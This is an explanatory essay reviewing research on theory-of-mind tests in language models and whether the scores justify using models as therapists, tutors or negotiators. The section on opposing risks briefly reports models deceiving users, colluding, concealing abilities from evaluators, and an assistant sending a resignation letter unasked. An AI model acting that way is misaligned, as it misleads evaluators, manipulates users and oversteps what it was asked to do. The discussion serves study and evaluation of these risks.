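# Apparent Social Competence in Language Models and the Risk of Deploying Them as Therapists, Tutors and Negotiators

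## Theory of mind and the argument from test scores to social roles

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to use these to predict what they will do. A driver uses it when she slows down for a pedestrian who has not seen the car, and a teacher uses it when he works out why a pupil keeps getting the same sum wrong. Psychologists have measured it in children since the early 1980s, mostly with short stories about a character who is mistaken about something. Researchers have recently given the same stories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the models have often answered correctly. People already talk to chatbots as counsellors, companions and tutors, and researchers are trying them out as negotiators. A person needs theory of mind to do any of these jobs well. The question is whether the test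 results are a reason to trust a model with these jobs.

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. They usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, so that it replies to a user instead of just continuing the text. They did not build it to take psychology tests, and whatever it can do on them comes from this training.

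### From a chimpanzee to the Sally-Anne test

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wanted to know whether a chimpanzee understands what a person is trying to do. They called the ability a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because someone who attributes them can use them to predict behaviour. A fourteen-year-old chimpanzee called Sarah watched short videotapes of an actor in a cage struggling to get at bananas. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.

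Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah understood that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They conceded that the experiment alone could not rule out that Sarah had met similar problems in her own life and picked the picture that completed a familiar sequence. Sceptics now explain language models' scores in much the same way.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others suggested a stricter test, the false-belief test, in which a character believes something untrue and the subject must say what the character thinks or will do. Bloom and German (2000) set out its logic in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. If someone looking for chocolate is right about where it is, you can predict where they will go from its real location, without considering their beliefs. You need to consider their belief only when it is false, because they will then look in the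 wrong place.

The best-known version is the Sally-Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. A child who says "the box" has given the marble's real location, which Sally has no way of knowing. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the start, to rule out a lapse of memory as the reason for a wrong answer.

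Children usually begin to pass false-belief tests at around four. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies of these tests, nearly all of which offered two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Up to about three years and five months, children did worse than chance. At three years and eight months they were right half the time, and from four years on they did reliably better than chance. They improve quickly but not all at once. On the pooled curve, a child of four years and eight months still gets about one question in four wrong.

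Passing counts as evidence in a child for several reasons beyond Dennett's. Younger children's mistakes are systematic, so a child who answers "the basket" has overcome a strong pull towards the real location. Wellman and colleagues also found no significant difference between asking where the character will look and asking what the character thinks, or between a story about a doll and one about a real person. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, also point to a large body of work that ties these tests to landmarks in children's social development. Children's friendships, lying and ways of persuading people all vary with their grasp of false belief. Van der Meulen and her co-authors note that no comparable landmarks exist for language models.

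That is a problem of construct validity, which concerns whether a test measures the ability it is named for in the kind of subject who takes it. The problem arises even with children. Bloom and German argued that a child needs more than theory of mind to pass the false-belief test, since she must follow a story with two characters, remember two locations and grasp that "will look" does not mean "should look". She can also fail despite having a good deal of theory of mind. In one experiment they describe, two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf were more likely to name it and gesture towards it if their parent had not seen where it went. Failing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a child lacks theory of mind. Passing is stronger evidence that she has it, and Bloom and German thought it would be "big news" if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed.

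Success on the test is impressive in a two-year-old because she has no other obvious way to reach the answer. It is less impressive in a language model, whose training text contains many retellings of the test along with the solution.

### Orders of belief

Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket is a first-order belief. A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's mental state. Suppose Sally peeps through the window and sees Anne move the marble to the box, and Anne does not notice her. Sally now knows that the marble is in the box, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. Children typically learn to answer questions about second-order beliefs about two years after questions about first-order ones.

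These roles involve both first-order and second-order beliefs. A tutor who sees that a student believes 0.15 is larger than 0.3 has identified a first-order belief. Second-order beliefs matter when a therapist notices that a client believes the therapist is disappointed in him, or when a seller wonders what the buyer thinks she will accept. People find long chains of such beliefs hard, and Premack and Woodruff put the point of discomfort at about four steps.

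Researchers count the orders in these chains in two ways, which can make results look further apart than they are. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) counts every mental state, including the reasoner's own, so "I think you believe that she knows" is third-order. Studies in the Sally-Anne literature start counting at the belief the reasoner attributes to someone else, which makes the same sentence second-order.

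### Four steps from a score to a role

The case for deployment, spelled out, runs like this:

1. The model passes tests that children pass.
2. So it has the ability that those tests measure in children.
3. So it will use that ability with a real person.
4. So it is safe enough to act as a therapist, tutor or negotiator.

Few people defend the whole argument from test scores to social roles, and different authors defend different steps. The least disputed step is that models pass theory of mind tests. In *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Nguyen (2025) cites studies in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, performed as well as children aged seven to ten, and as well as adults on some standard tests. Nguyen also notes that most models of that generation did much worse than people on harder tests designed for language models.

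Whether passing these tests shows that a model has theory of mind is more contentious. The psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested in 2023 that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in these models, and later reported that GPT-4 matched six-year-olds. Van der Meulen and colleagues list the belief that current systems already have theory of mind as one of four misconceptions in the field, but they also think that outright dismissals understate the results, since children too seem to acquire parts of the ability through language. Nguyen takes an intermediate view. Researchers can decode a story character's beliefs from a model's internal activity, and Nguyen counts this as some evidence of a real but limited and easily disrupted capability.

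Street, a researcher at Google, gives the fullest account of what theory of mind could do for a model used with real people in therapy, companionship, teaching and everyday assistance. A model that could tell why someone typed "help me file my tax return" would know whether to find an adviser, fill in the form or explain how taxes work. It could soften its tone for a user in distress, or match an explanation to what a learner already understands. An assistant in a negotiation could pick the right moment to raise a contentious point. Street presents nearly all of this as possibility, makes the benefits depend on accurate inferences, and leaves to future research whether models adapt their tone or content to a user's state of mind at all. The paper is therefore good support for the claim that the ability would be valuable in these roles, but it does not assert that models exercise it there.

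The argument from test scores to social roles is open to doubt even for people. Van der Meulen and colleagues review evidence that adults rely on habit and scripts for much of their social life, and consider another person's perspective only when they run into a problem. Someone who is able to take another's perspective may therefore fail to notice when a situation calls for it. A false-belief test doesn't measure this noticing, because the experimenter asks the subject what Sally thinks. The subject is also only observing a story about other people. A client in a counselling chat gives no such prompt, and the model is one of the two participants.

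None of Street, Nguyen or van der Meulen's group claims that a model is safe in the role. Street warns that misreadings become critical once a model can act on them, and gives the example of an assistant that sends a resignation letter after its user grumbles about a boss. The full argument is easier to find in compressed form. For example, a school takes all four steps at once if it reads that a model "performs like a nine-year-old" on social reasoning and concludes that the model will understand nine-year-olds.

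The conclusion could still be true even if the argument for it is bad. Programs sometimes do well at a social task without any theory of mind. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe one that learned a negotiation game called Coloured Trails from records of human play, and did about as well as a program that explicitly reasoned about its opponent's beliefs. A tutor that had seen enough wrong answers might likewise give the right hint without representing anything about the student. It is harder to say whether it would cope with an unusual student, which is where one would expect it to fail. A system's performance in its role therefore needs to be measured directly, whether or not the system has a theory of mind.

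### Two risks that pull in opposite directions

A model can do harm because it seems to have theory of mind but lacks it. It can also do harm if it has theory of mind and someone, or the model itself, uses that ability against the user. Street makes nearly the same distinction between communication failures caused by inaccurate inferences about mental states and manipulation made possible by accurate ones.

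Nguyen's survey is mainly about the harm that theory of mind itself could cause. It cites work in which models inferred a writer's age, gender, education and social status from text, even after anonymisation, and other work in which such information became easier to extract from a model as the conversation went on. Nguyen argues that better theory of mind could expose people's beliefs and preferences in the same way, which would help anyone running a scam or a disinformation campaign. The survey also covers models that deceive their users, and groups of models that collude or escalate conflicts. In humans too, the ability can accompany harmful behaviour. Street cites research which found that ringleader bullies have better theory of mind than their followers or their victims.

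A high score is reassuring if the worry is that the model lacks the ability, but concerning if the worry is manipulation. In the first case, the evaluator's main concern is that the test overstates the model's ability; in the second, it is that the test understates it, perhaps because a misaligned model conceals its ability from evaluators, as Nguyen suggests it might. Training a model to better work out what a patient believes would reduce the first kind of harm but could well increase the second. The argument from test scores to social roles depends on the model having the ability, so the most direct threat to the argument is the possibility that the model lacks the ability or doesn't use it.

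### Apparent competence and the competence gap

Apparent competence is the ability that a user, buyer or evaluator attributes to a model based on its scores or its conversation. The competence gap is the difference between that and how well the model performs in the role. If a clinic expects a chatbot to recognise nine in ten clients who hint at suicide, and it recognises six, the gap is three clients in ten. The gap depends on who is judging the model as well as on the model itself, because a psychiatrist and a lonely teenager may infer different levels of ability from the same fluent reply.

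Conversation alone can make a system seem much more competent than it is, as users' reactions to ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, showed. Street cites a survey in which 67 per cent of 300 US residents were willing to attribute some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. Someone can believe that ChatGPT is conscious without believing that it is socially skilled, but the figure suggests how readily people attribute a mind to a system that writes fluently. The gap between apparent and actual competence causes harm largely through reliance, which means acting on a model's output without checking it.

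Researchers have come at all this with quite different methods, and each method bears on a different part of the argument.

| Kind of study | What researchers measure | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed psychology tests | Answers to stories written for people, and to altered copies of them | Whether the model passes; with altered copies, also whether it has the ability |
| Tests of using a belief | Whether the model predicts or judges an action correctly, given what a character believes | Whether it uses the ability, at least on paper |
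| Studies of internal workings | What the network computes on the way to an answer | Whether it has the ability |
| Experiments on human judgement | How much understanding people credit to a model | No step of the argument; they measure apparent competence |
| Clinical and classroom trials | Patients' symptoms, students' learning | Whether it is safe and useful in the role |
| Payoff experiments in negotiation | The money or points each side ends up with | Whether it uses the ability, and how well it does in the role |
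| Records of public use | Real conversations and reported harms | Whether it is safe in the role |

Many studies of therapy and teaching use simulated patients or students, played by an actor or another model. These studies fall somewhere between written tests and trials with real people. Researchers can use them to catch dangerous replies before any patient reads them, but they need a trial to learn whether patients get better.

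## What models score on children's tests, and on altered versions

Much of the debate about language models and theory of mind goes back to early 2023, when Michal Kosinski released *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. He gave several models forty false-belief stories and matched their scores to the ages at which children do equally well. A version of GPT-3 from May 2020 solved about 40 per cent of the stories, like a child of three and a half, and a version from January 2022 solved 70 per cent, like a six-year-old. These first numbers turned out to be far too high for most of the models he tested. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reviews the claims that followed Kosinski's paper, including one that GPT-4 had "a very advanced theory of mind".

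### The transparent bag

Half of Kosinski's stories are of the Sally-Anne kind. In the other half, a character finds a container with a misleading label. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, and she reads the label. The model then completes sentences about her. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so an experimenter can measure how likely it is to give each answer. GPT-3.5, then the best of the models, correctly gave "popcorn" a probability of 100 per cent when the sentence was about what Sam sees on opening the bag, and "chocolate" 99 per cent when it was about what she believes is inside.

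Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the same story by making the bag out of transparent plastic. In the original, Sam has only the label to go on, so she forms a false belief about what is in the bag. In the altered story the label is still wrong, but she can see the popcorn through the plastic, so she should believe that the bag contains popcorn. This small change in wording reverses the right answer, but GPT-3.5 still assigned a 95 per cent probability to "chocolate" and none to "popcorn".

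The model did better on a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, favouring "popcorn" by 58 per cent to 36. An earlier draft of Ullman's paper had reported "chocolate" for this sentence too. As far as he could tell, a stray double space in the story had changed the model's answer.

Ullman wrote seven more alterations, and GPT-3.5 got the character's belief wrong in all of them. In one, Sam cannot read. In another, she filled the bag and wrote the label herself. He also altered a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. I think the most damaging result, at least logically, comes from a version where both men come back and the question is where Mark thinks the cat is. Mark moved the cat himself, yet the model gave the basket a probability of 99 per cent. This version adds no transparent plastic or trusted friend, and only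 changes which character the question is about.

Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine got a hundred small multiplications right and then failed on 213 × 261, people would suspect that it had memorised the small ones, rather than credit it with 99 per cent. Kosinski replied that Ullman had picked two of the forty tasks, and that a handful of failures is weak evidence of how often a model fails. He added that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it hasn't learned what transparency implies, much as a poor child might miss a question on an intelligence test because he has never heard of a regatta.

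Kosinski also made his own test much harder. In the final version of *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, every false-belief story comes with three controls in which the character's belief is true. For example, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Kosinski then swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in all four stories to make eight, and had the model complete two sentences about each, one on the facts and one on Sam's belief. A model solved the task only if it got all sixteen right. A model guessing between two words each time would do so about once in 65,000 attempts.

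GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks: 18 of the 20 with misleading labels and 12 of the 20 of the Sally-Anne kind. The January 2022 model that Kosinski compared to a six-year-old solved 5 per cent. The model that Ullman tested solved 90 per cent of the original stories, 60 per cent after Kosinski fixed flaws that reviewers had found, and 20 per cent with the controls. Ullman was therefore right about that generation of models, and scores on false-belief stories without controls had badly overstated what they could do. GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95 per cent to 75.

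Kosinski equated GPT-4's score of 75 per cent with the performance of six-year-olds, but the comparison is shaky. He took the children's figures from the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, whose pooled curve shows children getting 75 per cent of questions right at about four years and eight months. Also, the children's figure is the share of individual questions answered correctly, while GPT-4's is the share of tasks on which it got all sixteen prompts right. A model that got 98 per cent of prompts right, with its mistakes scattered at random, would solve only about 72 per cent of the tasks. Kosinski acknowledges that his scoring was stricter than is usual with people, so the comparison may well understate GPT-4's performance.

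### Children and adults on the same tests

A comparison is fairer when people and models answer the same questions and are marked the same way. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) tested eleven models alongside 37 children aged seven to eight and 36 aged nine to ten in the Netherlands. The younger group took first-order and second-order Sally-Anne tests and the Strange Stories test, in which characters lie, joke or speak sarcastically. In one story, a girl who wanted a rabbit gets a pile of books and says she is happy with them. Children and models earned one point for the right answer and up to two more for explaining it. The older group answered true-or-false questions about longer stories, such as whether Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew where a shop was.

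Most of the models did worse than the children, but GPT-4 did better on all three tests overall. To check whether the models were recalling published stories, van Duijn and colleagues wrote two new versions of the Sally-Anne tests and the Strange Stories. One version changed only names and objects, and the other used a completely new story about the same kind of belief. The larger models did about as well on the new Strange Stories as on the old ones, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored well below the children on new second-order Sally-Anne stories.

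The children scored low, averaging 0.45 out of 1 on the first-order Sally-Anne test and 0.225 on the second-order one. They had to read the stories on a screen and type their explanations, which is hard for a seven-year-old regardless of how well she understands what Sally believes. Some of GPT-4's lead is probably due to its better reading and writing.

Adults are a tougher benchmark than children. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 250 adults on five tests. They ran each test in fifteen separate chats per model and wrote new items for the four tests that were already public. The adults and the models all scored almost perfectly on false belief. GPT-4 beat the adults at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining strange stories, but did worse at spotting a faux pas.

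In one of the faux pas stories, Lisa tells Jill, who has just bought new curtains, that the curtains are horrible. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would feel hurt. But when Strachan and colleagues asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't make this clear, which counted as wrong. When they asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, GPT-4 got every item right, so it could make the inference but had been too cautious to commit to it. Llama 2, the weakest model on most of the other tests, was nearly perfect on the original faux pas test. Further variations suggested that this success was illusory and may have come from a habit of attributing ignorance to the speaker, which is always correct in the standard test.

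The highest scores relative to people come from tests of long chains of belief. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) gave five models and a large sample of adults true-or-false statements about short stories. The statements ran from second to sixth order on the count that includes the reasoner's own mental state, or from first to fifth on the Sally-Anne count. GPT-4 matched the adults overall, and Google's Flan-PaLM came close. At sixth order GPT-4 did better than the adults, though few conversations between a therapist and a client depend on a sixth-order belief. A program could have an advantage because it copes well with deeply nested sentences, so the researchers also included factual statements of similar grammatical complexity.

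### Shortcuts

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested language models on six theory of mind tasks. The title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof in the early 1900s, until a psychologist found that he was responding to small involuntary movements by the people asking the questions. The models showed some ability, but it broke down on examples written to trick them, and the researchers concluded that the models relied on shallow shortcuts. Kosinski accurately cites the paper among those that found abilities resembling theory of mind, but omits its main conclusion.

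Shortcuts may come from developers training newer models on the tests. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter responding to Kosinski, think this likely because scores rose so suddenly, though they offer no direct evidence that any developer did it. A model trained this way should find false beliefs where there are none, so they propose a version of the test with a transparent container, much like the one Ullman had already tried with GPT-3.5. They also want tests with a completely different structure, because changing only the names and objects leaves the old pattern in place.

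### Models that reason before they answer

Developers have since trained "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The training rewards them for answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four of them: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 3 mini. They also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. Every score on the Sally-Anne tests was perfect except Grok 3 mini's 0.67 on the second-order version.

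Ullman's stories have been public since 2023 and may be in the training data, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. One story replaced the popcorn with a shoe box labelled "nike shoes" but full of toys. An answer earned full marks if both it and the reasoning were right, and half marks if the reasoning came close or the model corrected itself when asked why. The table compares GPT-3.5's results on Ullman's stories with the average score of the four reasoning models on the new ones.

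| Alteration | GPT-3.5: probability of the wrong belief | Reasoning models: average score on new stories (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading label, but the container is transparent | 95% | 0.94 |
| Misleading label, but the character cannot read | 98% | 0.81 |
| Misleading label, but a trusted friend has explained | 97% | 0.94 |
| Misleading label, but the character wrote it | 87% | 0.88 |
| Moved object, but the containers are transparent | 94% | 0.13 |
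| Moved object, but it sits on top of the containers | 97% | 0.00 |
| Moved object, but the mover has told the character | 97% | 1.00 |

Claude averaged 0.71 across all these questions with reasoning and 0.50 without it. Without reasoning, it once answered that Jake would believe the label on the box, even though Jake had put the toys in and written the label himself. It changed its answer when the experimenters asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the models already had most of the ability and that reasoning lets them use it more reliably. That fits the results, but giving half marks for a corrected answer is generous if the model is going to work with the public, because a client who gets a bad first reply may not ask why.

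Every model scored zero on two of the altered stories, apart from GPT-5's half marks on the first. In that story, Adu puts a flower in a clear plastic bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is at school. In the other, Lin moves the flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. Adu only has to glance around the room to see where it is.

De Haan and colleagues suspect that these stories require the reader to picture the room. People do this without noticing, whereas a model has to work out in several steps that a flower on a suitcase is in plain view. The researchers point out that one of the few Strange Stories the models had trouble with was also visual. In it, a father walks into a flour-covered kitchen and remarks on how clean it is. Two of the models considered sarcasm but decided that he hadn't seen the mess.

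There is a simpler explanation for the aquarium story. The same models did well with the transparent shoe box, but that story includes the hint "you can see what is inside", and the aquarium story has no such hint. If the hint made the difference, the models are probably failing to infer "Adu can see it" from "transparent", and may not need anything like a mental picture.

The wording may also partly explain the wrong answers. In Ullman's version of the story about objects on top of containers, the character looks around the room. De Haan and colleagues left that sentence out but kept the one saying he doesn't know what happened while he was away, so a careful human reader could answer that Adu will start with the chest, where he left the flower. GPT-3.5 failed even with the extra sentence, but GPT-5 might not.

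Claude's written reasoning on the suitcase story gives the sceptics some support. Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and gave the classic answer, which was wrong for this version. Pang and colleagues would expect that mistake from a model trained on the test. De Haan and colleagues considered this explanation but preferred their own. They also caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so the phrase is suggestive at best.

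More reasoning sometimes lowers scores. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three large sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, and worse on ToMATO, which is based on conversations. Results were mixed on HiToM, whose stories involve deception and beliefs up to the fourth order. When OpenAI's o3 model was switched from its lowest reasoning-effort setting to its highest, its accuracy on HiToM dropped from 0.838 to 0.693, but its accuracy on the other two sets barely changed.

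Gong and colleagues attribute the drop to a kind of collapse in long chains of reasoning, but some of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM may be ones it never got to finish. Where possible, the researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens (word fragments), which is roughly 8,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. When they made a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and answer, its score rose from 0.481 to 0.706, which fits either explanation. Reasoning models also did much better on HiToM without the multiple-choice options, apparently because they had been picking the option that fitted best instead of working out the answer.

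All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released considerably stronger ones. The failures on the aquarium and suitcase stories therefore show where those models went wrong, but are a poor guide to how a current model would answer.

### What a high score is evidence of

Researchers who agree on the scores still disagree about how to interpret them. Hu, Sosa and Ullman attribute much of this disagreement to ambiguity about whether the goal is to test if models match human behaviour or if they match the computations behind it. Good answers across a wide enough range of stories would establish a match in behaviour, but they are evidence of matching computations only to the extent that no simpler process could have produced them.

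Ullman belongs to the second camp. He expected later models to pass his alterations, but argued in advance that this would not prove they had theory of mind. He points out that we don't judge minds by output alone. It is rude to ignore a person who wishes you a nice day, but not a recording that does. Children learn from far less language than models do, and we have reason to think they are built differently, so it is consistent to trust a false-belief test with a child and distrust it with a machine. Ullman accepts that a machine could have theory of mind in principle, but he thinks a test score could never be enough to establish it, and that one would also have to examine how the model arrives at its answers.

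The altered stories are also flawed as evidence. Strachan and colleagues gave a set like Ullman's to 757 people, who failed on half of them. People presumably have theory of mind, so failing an altered story cannot show that a model lacks it. The stories also test whether the reader thinks about transparency and lines of sight, and Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether people and models had overlooked the physics or stuck to a familiar script. This weakens Ullman's argument about what models lack, but it does less to support deploying them, because misreading a situation is still an error even if many people would make it too.

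Kosinski, following Alan Turing, argues that whether a model really has theory of mind hardly matters in practice, because a machine that behaves as if it does will affect people in much the same way. De Haan and colleagues take the same approach. As far as safety goes, this seems right: a patient who gets good replies is no worse off if the model lacks theory of mind. But nobody can test every conversation with patients in advance, so evaluators have to use tested cases to predict untested ones. Knowing whether the model responds to the details of a story or to a familiar pattern helps a great deal with that. For example, if a student misreads a question and writes that 0.15 is larger than 0.3, a tutor with GPT-3.5's weakness would diagnose the usual misconception about decimals and teach her something she already knows.

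Construct validity also matters for prediction. Van Duijn and colleagues call these tests validated "quick probes" when people take them, because people's scores correlate with their social abilities outside the test. In a model, these abilities may not correlate at all. GPT-4 scored higher than adults on irony and lower on faux pas, and it solved only 60 per cent of Kosinski's Sally-Anne tasks once he added controls. No ordinary six-year-old has a profile like that, so calling the model a six-year-old does very little to help a school or a clinic predict what it will do.

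A test may also be hard for children and models for different reasons. A three-year-old fails the Sally-Anne test because the marble's real location strongly influences her answer. GPT-3.5 failed the altered versions by attributing a false belief to a character who could see the truth. A model that makes this mistake can still pass a test designed to catch the child's, so Kosinski could detect it only by adding true-belief controls.

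Repeated games can help show whether the ability extends beyond stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play such games against a computer opponent. In one game, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk, and the computer is an employer that decides whether to inspect. The computer adapts to what the employee seems to expect. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted to opponents of different sophistication and did better than people.

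An older model, GPT-4.1, averaged 18.5 points a round in the employee game, and 27.8 when instructed to predict the employer's move first. It evidently could anticipate its opponent but didn't do so unprompted. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved with the same instructions, from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance.

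## Tests of using a belief rather than naming it

A tutor who works out that a student thinks 0.15 is larger than 0.3 has done only half the job. She still has to predict which sums he will get wrong and pick one that will show him why. Correctly stating what another person believes, wants or feels is explicit theory of mind. Applied theory of mind is using that mental state to predict behaviour, judge an action or choose one's own. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, point out that some people with clinical conditions have the first and struggle with the second. They measure the difference in language models with a subtraction:

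explicit-to-applied gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

A model that is bad at both kinds of question also has a gap near zero, so they report the two accuracies as well.

Some language models are nearly perfect at saying what a character knows but worse than chance at predicting what she will do. Wellman and colleagues found no significant gap of this kind in children on false-belief tests.

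### Mary and the mouldy crisps

The clearest examples come from SimpleToM, a test that Yuling Gu and colleagues first released in 2024. It has 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Every story comes with three questions, each with two possible answers:

1. Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware that the crisps are mouldy? (No.)
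2. Behaviour: will Mary pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. Judgement: Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The first question is explicit and the other two are applied. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", so the reader has to know that people can't see into a closed can.

Saxena and colleagues gave the test to three small models that anyone can download. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the gap in percentage points.

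| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 | 51.5 | 71.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 83.4 | 50.7 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 21.0 |
| GPT-oss-20B (OpenAI) | 100.0 | 69.6 | 3.1 | 57.6 | 63.6 |

Llama almost always recognised that the character was unaware, but then usually predicted that she would act as if she knew. Its average of 51.5 per cent, seen alone, would look like guessing. GPT-oss-20B failed differently, usually predicting that a character like Mary would pay but almost never accepting that paying was reasonable. A model like that would respond poorly to a client who blames herself for missing an illness she had no way of noticing.

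A score of 3.1 per cent on a question with two answers can't come from guessing, so the model must strongly favour the wrong one. A similar bias could explain some of the high scores. The character is unaware in every SimpleToM story, so the right answers are always "no", the uninformed action and "reasonable". A model that answered "no" to every question about awareness would score 100 per cent on mental states without reading the stories. SimpleToM has no equivalent of Kosinski's true-belief controls, which would catch this shortcut, so 99.4 per cent is weaker evidence of explicit theory of mind than it looks. The wrong judgements are still failures, because a model that disapproves of Mary whatever she knew is ignoring what she knew.

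The three models are small by current standards, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether larger ones have the same gap. Gu and colleagues found it in the leading models of their time, which scored above 95 per cent on mental states, below 50 per cent on behaviour and below 25 per cent on judgement. Saxena and colleagues' scoring method may also have lowered GPT-oss-20B's scores. They counted the option each model rated most probable immediately after the question as its answer, so GPT-oss-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, apparently had no chance to do so.

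The gap is also much smaller on other tests. OpenToM has longer stories about people with different preferences, and Saxena and colleagues compared its questions about a character's attitude with those that require several steps of inference about the character's beliefs. The gaps ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points, but every model got less than half of each kind right.

### Reminders, examples and extra training

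A model might fail the applied questions because it can't do some of the reasoning they require, or because it is able to do that reasoning but doesn't apply it. Saxena and colleagues tried several kinds of help to find out which.

The simplest is a reminder, which Gu and colleagues invented. The model first answers the question about what Mary knows, and the experimenter then pastes that answer above the question about what she will do. This raised Llama's accuracy on the behaviour question from 28.9 to 63.2 per cent. Gu and colleagues had seen a similar rise in GPT-4o, from 49.5 to 82.8 per cent.

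Another kind of help is to show the model a solved example, here a behaviour question about a similar story, which raised Llama's score to 66.0 per cent. The third, test-time training, temporarily changes the model. The researchers attach a small set of extra weights, adjust them in three steps to make the right answer to the solved example more probable, ask the new question, and then reset the extra weights. On its own, this brought Llama only to 37.1 per cent. Combined with the reminder, it reached 69.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from the reminder.

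Judgement improved much less. The reminder and the extra training together raised Llama's score from 26.2 per cent to 33.7, while the solved example lowered it to 14.0. GPT-oss-20B rose from 3.1 per cent to 42.2 at best, after an example from a different kind of story, but this was still below the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

Improvement after the reminder is the best evidence that the model already had the ability, because the reminder contains only what the model has already said. If Llama does better after rereading its own "no", it had the information and wasn't using it. The other two kinds of help supply a correct answer, and the correct answers in SimpleToM always follow the same pattern, so the model may just be picking up that pattern. Saxena and colleagues accept that an improvement doesn't prove the model already had the knowledge, and that continued failure doesn't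 prove it could never do the task.

A developer could build the reminder into a product by having the system write down what the user knows before each reply. That would probably help, but the experimenters had already chosen which fact to ask about. A client mentions dozens of things in an hour, and the system would have to identify on its own which of them he has misunderstood.

### Beliefs that change

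People in therapy or at school also change their minds, which a two-sentence story can't capture. DynToM, a test that Yang Xiao and colleagues published in 2025, follows two characters through five scenes. In one trial, Henry grows suspicious of some hotel guests, learns that they were on a scavenger hunt, and later suspects a member of staff of theft. Some questions are about what Henry believes in a single scene, and others are about how his belief changes over the five. Xiao and colleagues found that the models of the time did far worse than people.

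The small models that Saxena and colleagues tested did badly too. Qwen got 35.7 per cent of the questions right, Llama 19.7 and GPT-oss-20B 13.0, when guessing would give about 14. The researchers then gave the models a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for each scene. Scores rose only to 42.2, 22.0 and 14.5 per cent, although the table should have fixed most of the problem if the models had only been losing track of individual scenes. The models evidently also had trouble putting the changes together.

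Qwen scored about seven points higher on the questions about change than on those about a single scene, so the explicit-to-applied gap doesn't describe this failure well. A tutoring company that tested its model only for that gap would miss the problem.

### Choosing an action

Predicting what Mary will do is still a reader's task, since Mary doesn't react to the prediction. Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in 2024 that most theory of mind tests for language models measure only this kind of prediction. They call predicting another agent's behaviour literal theory of mind, and adapting to that agent functional theory of mind. A player who correctly predicts that her opponent will play rock, and then plays scissors, has literal but not functional theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues found that models that predicted a partner well often failed to adapt, even when the partner followed a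 very simple strategy. GPT-4.1 had the same problem in Sohail and colleagues' work-or-shirk game.

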